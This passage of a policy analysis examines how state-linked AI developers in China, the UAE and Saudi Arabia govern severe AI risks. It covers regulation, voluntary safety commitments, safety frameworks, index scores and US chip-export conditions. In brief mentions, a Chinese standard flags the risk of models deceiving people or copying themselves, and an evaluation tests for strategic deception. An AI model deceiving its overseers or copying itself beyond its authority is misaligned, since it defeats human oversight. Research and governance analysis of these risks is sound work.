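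China Mobile also distributes other developers' models. Huanxin, the platform it leads for state enterprises and their partners, opened with 274 open-source models, ten proprietary ones and datasets from fields such as energy, finance and defence. The operator of such a platform could require tests for dangerous abilities before listing a model. That requirement would affect far more developers than a rule for Jiutian alone, although users could still download most open models elsewhere.

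China Telecom's AI institute, TeleAI, works on the TeleChat models. *China Telecom unveils major AI strategy* (Ma, 2025) reports that by July 2025 China Telecom had built more than 80 industry models and over 20 agent applications for areas including manufacturing, education and emergency management, and that more than 20,000 businesses used them. The company was also working with over 30 central enterprises under SASAC's guidance. Its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, promised growth through responsible AI innovation but didn't define "responsible".

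These announcements give the numbers of models, customers and chips. They contain no results from tests of whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, and they don't identify anyone with the power to stop a release. These omissions are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies, because firms rarely discuss such tests in conference speeches and would normally report them in technical reports or model documentation.

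China Mobile keeps the weights of JT-4.1 Flash private, so it can watch for misuse in a way that Sberbank can't with GigaChat. But this also means outside researchers can study the model only through whatever access China Mobile gives them.

### The binding rules

China introduced binding interim measures for generative AI in 2023, three years before Russia passed its AI law. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces these requirements. China Daily describes China Mobile's Jiutian as the first model from a central state-owned enterprise to gain the regulator's approval for both its service and its algorithms, so state ownership did not exempt the company from the rules.

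The assessment is mainly about content. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban material such as calls to overthrow the state. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks to check, almost all about a model's output or the infringement of others' rights, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also tells developers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers, though it does for content.

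Content tests can catch some severe risks by accident. A set of questions about terrorism might include one about making explosives, and a model that answered it would lose marks. Still, like Russia's values check, the assessment gives developers more reason to work on political answers than to test for dangerous abilities.

The 2023 measures also leave a large gap in coverage. They apply to services for the public in China and exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Much of the "AI+" campaign consists of this kind of use, in power grids, factories and mines. A model that operates industrial equipment might therefore not need to pass an assessment that is required for a chatbot for teenagers, although other safety laws may apply to the equipment.

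Newer texts cover broader risks but impose few requirements. China amended its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to Japan's trade promotion body, JETRO (2026). The amendment added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks but set no thresholds for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 the national committee on cybersecurity standards issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, but the World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a reference document based on principles. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) covers a voluntary agreement between 31 internet companies on how agents handle personal data.

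The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research institutes, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It was set up mainly to represent China abroad. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA placed no binding frontier safety requirements on Chinese developers. They think its leading experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risks, but that the government's immediate priority is economic growth.

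SASAC holds the shares in these companies, while a separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration, approves their models. But both agencies answer to the Party, and a chairman with the rank of vice-minister outranks most of the officials who might inspect the company.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

China Mobile and China Telecom have not signed the Seoul commitments, but both signed a Chinese equivalent, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen companies signed it in December 2024, most of them private, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek. China Mobile signed through its parent group and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary, so on paper China Mobile's commitment covers more of the company.

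The signatories promise to:

- put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, and set "realistic" baselines for risk;
- have experts attack each model before its release or update, to find its weaknesses;
- protect training data and customers' data;
- test their hardware and software for security holes and prepare for incidents;
- tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks;
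- study the dangers of newer applications, such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements".

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that the Chinese commitments are so similar to the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, that they were probably modelled on them. The two sets differ most in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

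| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic" baselines |
| If no safeguard is good enough | Don't develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Emphasis of testing | Severe risks | Reliability, including in healthcare, finance and law |
| Open-source models | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

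Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show companies that it welcomed AI. When each company sets its own baseline, which only has to be realistic, managers have plenty of room to approve a launch.

One advantage of the Chinese text over Seoul's is that it also covers developers that trail the frontier. China Mobile promised to test JT-4.1 Flash before releasing it, however low the model scores.

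Although the commitments are voluntary, they also have official support. The industry ministry guides the alliance that organised them, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced them. Singer notes that an earlier pledge by the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. SASAC could go further without any new law by treating the commitments as an industry standard when it appraises compliance at China Mobile and China Telecom. There is no sign that it has done so.

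In July 2025, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* revised the commitments. It added a seventh, on international cooperation, and expanded the sixth to include assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. This is a step towards covering the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. But the revision also dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which makes the text weaker on loss of control. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

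Observers disagree about how much the companies have done. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from the second round and that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own. A reader commented beneath the article that this was misleading, saying that the second text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had published reports in July 2025 on how they had carried out the first one. If the reader is right, the Chinese commitments have been followed up more than foreign critics acknowledge, though the companies' self-reports are not independent checks.

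The alliance's plans for 2026 included a national platform for testing and validation, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The platform could greatly improve safety checks if it tested for dangerous abilities and published the results by company. If it tested only whether models work well in factories, it would support the "AI+" campaign more than safety.

### Zhipu

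Zhipu is a listed company with minority state shareholders, and SASAC does not evaluate its managers. It signed the Chinese commitments and was the only mainland Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although the organisers had approached others.

Zhipu is among the signatories that have not kept their main promise, which was to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers on public evidence and survey answers, found that Zhipu had not published one.

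| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers found Zhipu more open than other Chinese developers. It was one of only five companies to answer their survey, and it has some arrangements for responding to incidents. But they thought its rating owed more to Chinese regulation than to its own initiative, and they criticised it for relying on government guidance for the most extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

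Deferring to the state is an understandable strategy for a Chinese company, and it would work if the state had rules on severe risks. Under the present rules, a company can follow every instruction without ever testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. China Mobile and China Telecom have even more reason to wait for instructions, because their managers' careers depend on the Party.

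Zhipu's overall score was 0.88 out of 4.3, against 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu's minority state shareholders therefore seem to have made little difference to its score, though two companies are far too few to establish that. xAI in the United States also scored low, and Mistral in France came last, which is evidence against attributing low scores to Chinese origin or state money. The index doesn't grade China Mobile or China Telecom, so nobody has compared them with private developers on the same scale.

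### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that trains its own models. In July 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict use when a model crosses a "yellow line", and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a "red line". The Chinese commitments do not include suspension.

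The laboratory and Concordia AI then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against the framework. Elmgren and colleagues write that the tests covered dangers Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, such as strategic deception and help with biological or chemical weapons, and used software from the British government's AI safety institute. None of the models crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how close the work had come to British and American evaluations.

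The laboratory's incentives may explain part of the difference. As a research institute, it exists partly to produce careful studies of dangerous abilities, while at China Mobile such a study would take time away from the next release. Public money funds both organisations, which suggests that the task the state sets matters more than state ownership.

The framework doesn't bind China Mobile or China Telecom, and the laboratory has no power to stop them from releasing a model. In practice, SASAC has that power over both companies. It could require every central enterprise to send its large models to the laboratory before release and to follow the framework's red lines. The cost would be trivial compared with 7.4 trillion yuan of investment. The laboratory also doesn't answer to the managers whose launches it would delay.

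## G42 in Abu Dhabi

On paper, G42 has done more about severe AI risks than Sberbank, China Mobile or China Telecom. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a safety framework in February 2025. There is much less evidence that it tests its models as the framework describes. G42 also answers to the US government because it depends on American chips, but the US conditions seem to be about keeping the chips from unauthorized users, not about how dangerous G42's models are.

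### Who controls the company

G42 started in 2018 under the Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed's business group, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president.

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought a stake in G42 in 2020. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, invested $800m in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5bn in 2024. G42 rarely discloses how much its investors pay, so outsiders can't easily work out what share each holds.

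Whether G42 is state-owned depends largely on whether Sheikh Tahnoun controls it as a businessman or as a member of the government. The OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise is based on control as well as shares, so G42 meets it if he acts for the government and is a private company if he does not. His two roles are hard to separate in a monarchy where the ruling family holds the main offices of state. Most of G42's money has come from the UAE, but that could include the sheikh's own group as well as Mubadala.

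American official documents don't establish whether G42 is state-owned. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion". A year later, the same department listed G42 separately from the UAE's government agencies in an export rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The separate listing doesn't show that G42 is private, because the rule also excludes state-owned corporations from the government category.

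An Emirati official who wanted to fine G42 would have to challenge the national security adviser whether or not the company is labeled state-owned, so the label matters less for safety than it might seem.

The UAE also seems to have few binding rules for such an official to enforce. The national AI documents that G42 says it follows are ethics principles, guidelines, a strategy and a charter.

### The main board

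The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven directors when it reported on the board's year-end meeting in 2025:

| Director | Main position |
| --- | --- |
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed (chairman) | National security adviser |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance |
| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |
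| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 |
| Martin Edelman | General counsel of G42 |

The positions given for Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi come from Silver Lake's announcement of its investment in G42, so they may have changed since then.

State officials hold three of these seven board seats, one short of a majority. Two of the other directors are G42 executives who work under the sheikh as chairman, so the state can probably still win board votes.

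Nobody on the list is clearly independent of both the managers and the controlling owner. Durban's firm, Silver Lake, raises money from Mubadala, which announced a $2bn investment in a Silver Lake fund a few months before the firm invested in G42. Smith comes closest to independence, since Microsoft could survive losing G42. But G42 is also a Microsoft customer, having moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud service as part of the 2024 deal.

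Smith's presence on the board still has some value. Microsoft has its own frontier safety framework, one of the twelve that METR compares, so at least one director comes from a company that has had to think about dangerous AI capabilities. Smith also answers to people outside the UAE. By contrast, the public doesn't know who Sberbank's directors are.

According to the Media Office, the board wants G42 to expand its safety frameworks. It also wants the company to deploy AI agents in healthcare, finance and government services, and to strengthen the UAE's position as a pioneer of "AI-native nations". This last aim is a political mandate. G42 can show progress towards it by deploying more agents, whereas holding one back would look like a delay.

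### How the safety framework works

G42 wrote its Frontier AI Safety Framework with help from METR and from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk. It presented the framework at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

The process starts with tests for dangerous abilities, which G42 promises to run throughout a model's life. G42's summary of the framework lists two dangers: help with developing biological weapons, and automated cyberattacks. It describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions. However, the company's announcement, published by PR Newswire, refers to thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks" as if they already existed. The difference matters because a model that acts on its own could cause harm that nobody asked for, which a test for misuse might not reveal.

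The test results determine how much protection the model needs. G42 has one set of levels for how it deploys a model and another for how it guards the weights:

| Level | Deployment | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filters on users' requests, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
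| 3 | Attacks by expert testers and a release in phases | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | "Maximum" protocols for high-stakes models | "Maximum" measures |

The two sets of levels depend on each other. Suppose a model is good at breaking into computer networks. G42 could keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who seemed to be planning an attack, but that wouldn't help if someone stole the weights. Publishing the weights removes the same protection, so G42 should publish them only if the model is harmless enough for level 1. The summary doesn't specify what the "maximum" measures are at level 4, where protection matters most.

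If a model approaches a threshold, the announcement commits G42 to add safeguards, change how the model behaves or limit its deployment. A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and responds to incidents. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names its four members:

- Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer;
- Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk;
- Martin Edelman, the general counsel;
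- Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI.

None of these jobs is to launch products, the kind of separation Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends. Edelman also sits on the main board and could warn the directors directly. But all four are G42 executives, so they would have to stop a dangerous model that their own employer wants to release.

G42 therefore also promised some outside scrutiny. It would audit itself, have an external review every year and publish a transparency report. It planned to set up governance structures in the first six months and expand testing and monitoring in the next six. A third phase, from early 2026, includes more work with outsiders.

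### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). G42 came third:

| | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Median of the twelve |
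| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 35% | 24% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 41% | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 21% | 28% | 13% | 17% |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 32% | 7% | 16% |
| Overall | 24% | 34% | 33% | 18% | 18% |

A developer that the state probably controls scored higher than most of the private companies, including Microsoft, one of its shareholders. This is evidence that state control alone does not prevent a developer from writing a good framework. But 24% is still low, even allowing for a demanding standard.

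G42 owes its third place to governance, where only Anthropic did better. The four areas have equal weight, and without governance G42's average would fall to about 20%, putting it fifth behind OpenAI (33%), Anthropic (29%), and Meta and Google DeepMind (both 23%). G42 is close to the median at identifying and analysing risks, but it is one of only three companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI, that scored above 10% for explaining why they leave some dangers out.

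SaferAI also helped to write the framework it graded. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that others can check them. The advice may have made the framework better, but a company is also likely to score well when its assessor has advised it. G42's third place would be stronger evidence if another assessor had awarded it.

The scores also measure only what developers promise to do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework. They checked whether a framework includes a process, not how good the process is, so a developer could score well with thresholds that are far too high.

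### What G42 has delivered

The best public evidence of what G42 has done is its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in October 2025, eight months after the framework.

| Promise | Position in October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Governance structures within six months | Committees described; the top council "ready to actively engage" |
| A transparency report | Published, with a plan to update it every year |
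| An external review every year | Still a plan |
| Tests against the biological and cyber thresholds | No results |

The report describes several layers of oversight. A review committee assesses AI products and can halt a project in extreme cases. A separate committee handles frontier models and sensitive uses, and seems to have taken over the work of the Frontier AI Governance Board. Both committees pass their assessments to a responsible AI team, which gives approval. Employees and outsiders can raise concerns anonymously through a hotline that another company runs.

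If a committee thinks a project is too risky and the developers can't reduce the risk, the project does not proceed. This is a stronger promise than the three responses in the announcement. It is also easier to keep before development starts than after G42 has spent a large sum on training.

An executive council sits above the committees. It reports to G42's main board but gets its authority from the chief executive, who could presumably revoke that authority. The council is also supposed to ensure employees have incentives to raise concerns. This would address one of the main problems with rewarding launches, but the report doesn't describe the incentives.

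Managers can ask for exemptions from G42's responsible AI policy. They need approval in advance, and temporary exemptions require a return to compliance. Most large companies need a procedure like this, and a formal one is better than letting managers ignore the rules. Outsiders would learn more if G42 published how many exemptions it had granted and how many projects it had stopped.

Most of the figures in the report measure activity. For example, 92% of full-time employees had completed basic AI training, the policy contains 23 initiatives, and suppliers of AI systems must answer more than forty questions. These measures are useful, but a company could take all of them and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

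G42 tests its models and has helped develop evaluations for medical and energy systems, as well as AraGen, a ranking of Arabic models that counts harmlessness as one of six qualities. It requires both automated and manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and it has begun testing how models respond to security-related requests. None of this shows where a G42 model stands relative to the biological or cyber threshold.

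G42's models may have been too weak to reach the thresholds. If so, G42 could have published a short statement for each model, explaining which tests it had run and how far below the threshold the model fell. Such a statement would reveal few commercial secrets and be of little use to an attacker.

The annual external review G42 promised is also hard to verify. If the first year began with the framework's release, the first review was due by about February 2026. G42's framework page doesn't name a reviewer or give any findings. If a review took place privately, the public would have to trust G42 that it happened. METR and SaferAI advised on what the rules should be, but they did not certify that G42 follows them, so their help is no substitute for a review.

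### K2 Think V2

K2 Think V2, G42's joint model with the state university MBZUAI, was released in January 2026. The release was an obvious occasion to apply the framework. The transparency report came out three months earlier, so it couldn't cover the model. G42's framework page has no test results for any model, so the public can't tell whether G42 applied the framework to K2 Think V2.

It isn't clear whether G42 counts as a developer of K2 Think V2, and this affects which of its rules apply. If it does, the model belongs in the repository where the company tracks everything it builds, and the frontier committee may have to approve it. If the university is the developer and G42 only uses the model, G42's rules for outside suppliers apply. The questions for suppliers cover matters such as legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias, but G42's description of them doesn't mention biological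 weapons or cyberattacks.

MBZUAI was not among the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. A state that controls a company, a university and a research institute can choose which of them builds a model, and some of them may not have made safety commitments. There is no evidence that Abu Dhabi gave work to MBZUAI to avoid the commitments, and universities have good reasons to build models. Whatever the motive, this leaves a gap in coverage, which G42 could close by applying the framework to every model that carries its name.

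K2 Think V2 was probably not a frontier model, since the university's later K2 Horizon scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index. That might excuse G42 under the Seoul commitments. The excuse is weaker under G42's own framework, because the biological threshold depends on what a model enables a novice to do, not on how it compares with other models. The framework also treats open release as suitable only for models without significant security risks, and G42 can't know which models qualify without testing them.

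### American conditions on chips

The United States has more practical power over G42 than any safety body does. G42 wants to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and plans to fill it with American chips. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the concessions the company has made to get them.

Before Microsoft invested in 2024, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said the deal came with a binding agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

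The next large approval came in November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor their compliance.

The department didn't explain what the requirements were. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) called on it to publish them, mainly so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what rules applied. According to the same memo, a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would be about 7% of what one needs.

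More is known about what G42 has offered. In a statement from February 2026, G42 describes a secure computing environment that it developed under the guidance of both governments. The company screens the staff who work there, controls physical and electronic access, and keeps continuous logs. It also plans to:

- verify where the chips are and who has physical control of them;
- give regulators a continuous view of how it uses them;
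- use cryptography to trace which AI workloads run on them.

Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, praised the plan to Congress as a voluntary pilot. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). The secure environment was running by the spring, but the shared view for regulators was still under discussion (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

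In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. According to *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, this permission ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts. If the two companies haven't become American by then, they must apply to stay on the approved list. The commerce secretary decides after consulting the secretary of state and the US national security adviser, and considers American security interests and the applicant's compliance record.

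The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain presumably still depends on the conditional approval from November. The rule also provides for favourable review of chip licences involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with stakes in American AI developers.

### Diversion and model safety

The publicly known conditions deal with diversion, in which someone the United States wants to exclude gets the chips or remote access to them. China is the main worry. TNW reports that American officials were concerned about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies buy advanced servers through foreign subsidiaries.

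Suppose G42 trained a model on approved chips, in an approved building, with staff who had passed every check, and the model then gave a customer instructions for making a dangerous virus. As far as the published conditions show, G42 would not have broken them. Other American rules on who may use the chips, and for what, still apply. They could stop G42 from knowingly helping a weapons programme, but they don't require it to find out what its models can do.

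The unpublished requirements seem unlikely to include a test of each model. Officials would have good reason to mention one, but their statements refer instead to security, reporting and improper access.

Protection against diversion does reduce some AI risks. The access controls in G42's secure environment resemble levels 2 and 3 of its own security measures, so they also make it harder to steal the weights of a dangerous model. The logs could help investigators identify who misused a model on G42's servers. But neither would help once G42 released a model's weights.

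The conditions may also affect where G42's managers put their effort. If the company fails to account for its chips, it could lose access to them and be unable to finish its campus, but it faces no comparable penalty for skipping a biological test. A manager with limited time and staff will probably give priority to accounting for the chips.

The United States could change this by making model tests a condition of chip exports. It already has the leverage and a bureau that monitors compliance, and G42 has already named the dangers to test for. If G42 can trace the workloads on its chips, American officials could learn of a large training run while it is under way and ask for test results before the model is released. The same condition could apply to Humain.

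Washington's leverage is limited. It also wants to sell chips, and the Commerce Department presents the exports as a way to promote American dominance in AI. If the conditions became too demanding, Gulf buyers could turn to China, although G42 would then have to give up much of what it has built with American partners.

Some members of Congress have also questioned whether the American side is impartial. At the February hearing, Democrats brought up that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the purchase had influenced the approvals, saying that the United States wanted to export the chips anyway. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

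The April 2027 deadline may change who owns G42. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 could also set up a new company in the United States. It declined to comment on the talks.

A sale of G42 could affect safety more than any of the current chip conditions. A buyer such as Microsoft, which has its own safety framework, could insist on seeing test results and replace managers who ignored them. But a private majority owner would also want a return and might be as impatient for the next release as the current owners. If G42 instead reincorporated in the United States but kept its chairman and executives, the same people would decide whether to release a model.

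## The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia

Two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. G42 published its safety framework nine months later, but TII, the government research body behind the Falcon models, still hadn't published one by early 2026. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, started in May 2025, too late to sign in Seoul. Like G42, it relies on American chips, but it wasn't among the twelve companies that had published a framework by the end of 2025.

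### TII's overdue framework

According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory agreed to release details of its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. G42 presented its framework at that summit. METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed TII in December 2025 as one of six signatories that had not yet published one, and Stelling and colleagues named the same six in early 2026. TII may have published a framework since then, but it would have been about a year late at best.

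Lack of expertise is probably not the reason. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes TII's work as covering AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks, so the institute should have people who could write a policy. Its chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, told the magazine that Abu Dhabi's research had been "safe, transparent and sovereign by design" from the start. The article gives no test results, though, and "safe" could mean anything from answering politely to refusing to help make biological weapons.

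TII belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body that could presumably order TII to write a safety framework without a new law or a shareholder vote. But the council also promotes TII's Falcon models. Its secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, has praised the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit set up to lead Falcon's open release, for steering AI towards "greater transparency and accessibility". Because he has publicly backed open release, he would find it awkward to stop a release over a bad test result.

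As a government institute, TII presumably gets most of its money from the state and doesn't need to launch a model to pay its staff. That should give it time for testing, but it also means TII has few customers or investors who could punish it for skipping the tests. Its reputation also depends partly on releases, since Falcon brought it international attention in 2023 for the model's performance and openness.

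### Open release and the promise to stop

The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still act on this promise after release, by withdrawing the model if someone discovers a problem. TII publishes Falcon's weights, so it has to decide before release. Afterwards, it can stop work on the next model but can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

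Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and somebody discovers each mistake six months after release. If the developer runs the model itself, people have access to the dangerous ability for only those six months. If it has published the weights, they might have access for five years, until defences catch up. That is ten times as long, so the tests would have to miss only one dangerous model in a hundred to keep the average exposure the same.

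Evaluators would also need to train away the model's refusals and connect it to useful tools before measuring what it can do, because users can do the same once the weights are public. Techniques for getting more out of a model improve over time, so a model that falls just below a threshold could cross it months later with no change to its weights. TII would therefore need a safety margin, and it could offer each large model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

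According to Computer Weekly, the Falcon Foundation helps industries adapt Falcon to their needs and provides open computing resources for research. Someone adapting Falcon for a laboratory could unintentionally make it better at dangerous biology. The foundation could ask for tests in return for its computing resources, although users with their own chips wouldn't need its help. The foundation isn't on the list of Seoul signatories archived by AGORA, so it is unclear who would have to keep TII's promises if it took over a release.

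Open release may still be reasonable for some models. Researchers anywhere can examine Falcon without TII's permission, and Emirati organisations can keep using it if a foreign supplier cuts them off. TII has lately concentrated on small models, which are less likely to have severely dangerous abilities. A framework for such models could be short and easy to comply with. It could commit TII to publishing weights only when a model falls well below a stated threshold, and to including test results with each release. But small models are improving, and they run on ordinary computers, where nobody can monitor their use.

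### Humain's owners

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025 as a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF) that would operate and invest across the whole AI industry (PIF, 2025). He chairs both Humain and the fund, and he is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister. A Saudi official who wanted to block one of Humain's models would therefore work for a government led by the company's chairman. G42 has a similar problem with Sheikh Tahnoun, but he does not head the Emirati government.

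The fund no longer owns all of Humain, but it keeps 51%. On 1 November 2026 it announced that Aramco, the Saudi oil company, had completed the purchase of the other 49% through a subsidiary (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is contributing the $2.6 billion during 2026, along with computing power and other digital assets.

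Aramco's stake in Humain adds little private ownership, because the Saudi state also controls Aramco. Private investors hold only about 2% of Aramco, which gives them an indirect share of roughly 1% of Humain. They would therefore bear about 1% of any fine on Humain, compared with almost half of a fine on Sberbank.

Aramco could still make Humain more careful in some ways. It plans to use Humain's services in its industrial operations, so it would bear the loss if a faulty model damaged a refinery. It also has long experience of running dangerous plants, and a shareholder with 49% would normally have board seats. But its managers have less reason to worry about a model that helps a stranger abroad make a pathogen. They also want a return, and the deal announcement refers to "attractive margins".

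### What Humain is for

PIF (2026) describes the fund as a long-term investor with a mandate to drive Saudi Arabia's economic transformation, which is the purpose of Vision 2030, the national plan to make the country less dependent on oil. Under that plan, Humain's political mandate is to build an AI industry at home and sell its services abroad. The November announcement states the aim of becoming "one of the leading exporters of AI globally".

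Humain's own models, called ALLaM, specialise in Arabic. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists other products, including a chatbot, a line of computers called Horizon and a business product called Humain One. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that in November the chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced a rollout of the company's AI "stack" (the layers of hardware and software that make up an AI service) for December 2026 and a product called HUMAIN+ for 2027. As at private companies that announce launch dates, anyone who then asks for more testing is also asking the chief executive to miss a public deadline.

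Most of Humain's large published plans concern data centres:

| Data centres | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| All of Saudi Arabia, early 2026 | 467 megawatts |
| Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia, October 2026 | 84 megawatts |
| Humain's target for 2030, as reported in September | 1,900 megawatts |
| Humain's target for 2030, as announced with Aramco | 3,000 megawatts |
| Humain's target for 2034 | Over 6,000 megawatts |

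The two targets for 2030 may measure different things, since the lower one refers to AI computing capacity and the higher one to data centres, which also need power for cooling. Even the lower target is about four times Saudi Arabia's total capacity in early 2026. The lower target and the national figure come from *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

Much of this capacity will serve other companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia deal are for an unnamed American customer. Where Humain only provides the building and the chips, the customer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and Humain's main safety job is to stop anyone from stealing the weights or tampering with the machines. A policy written only for ALLaM would not cover this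 work, and G42's security levels would be a better starting point.

### Humain as an investor in other developers

Humain has also invested in the industry it buys from. It put $3bn into xAI, the American company that makes Grok, before SpaceX bought xAI, according to Arab News' *PIF’s Humain invests $3bn in Elon Musk’s xAI prior to SpaceX acquisition*. The stake was almost certainly too small to give Humain control of xAI, but a large investor can ask questions that the public can't. It isn't known whether Humain asked any about safety.

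Humain may soon have more influence over smaller companies. Amin said its planned $10bn venture fund could launch at a larger size by the end of 2026, and that it would back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. A fund that can set such conditions could also require start-ups to test their models for dangerous abilities, but so far the conditions Hancock reports are about economic development.

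### What the accounts reveal

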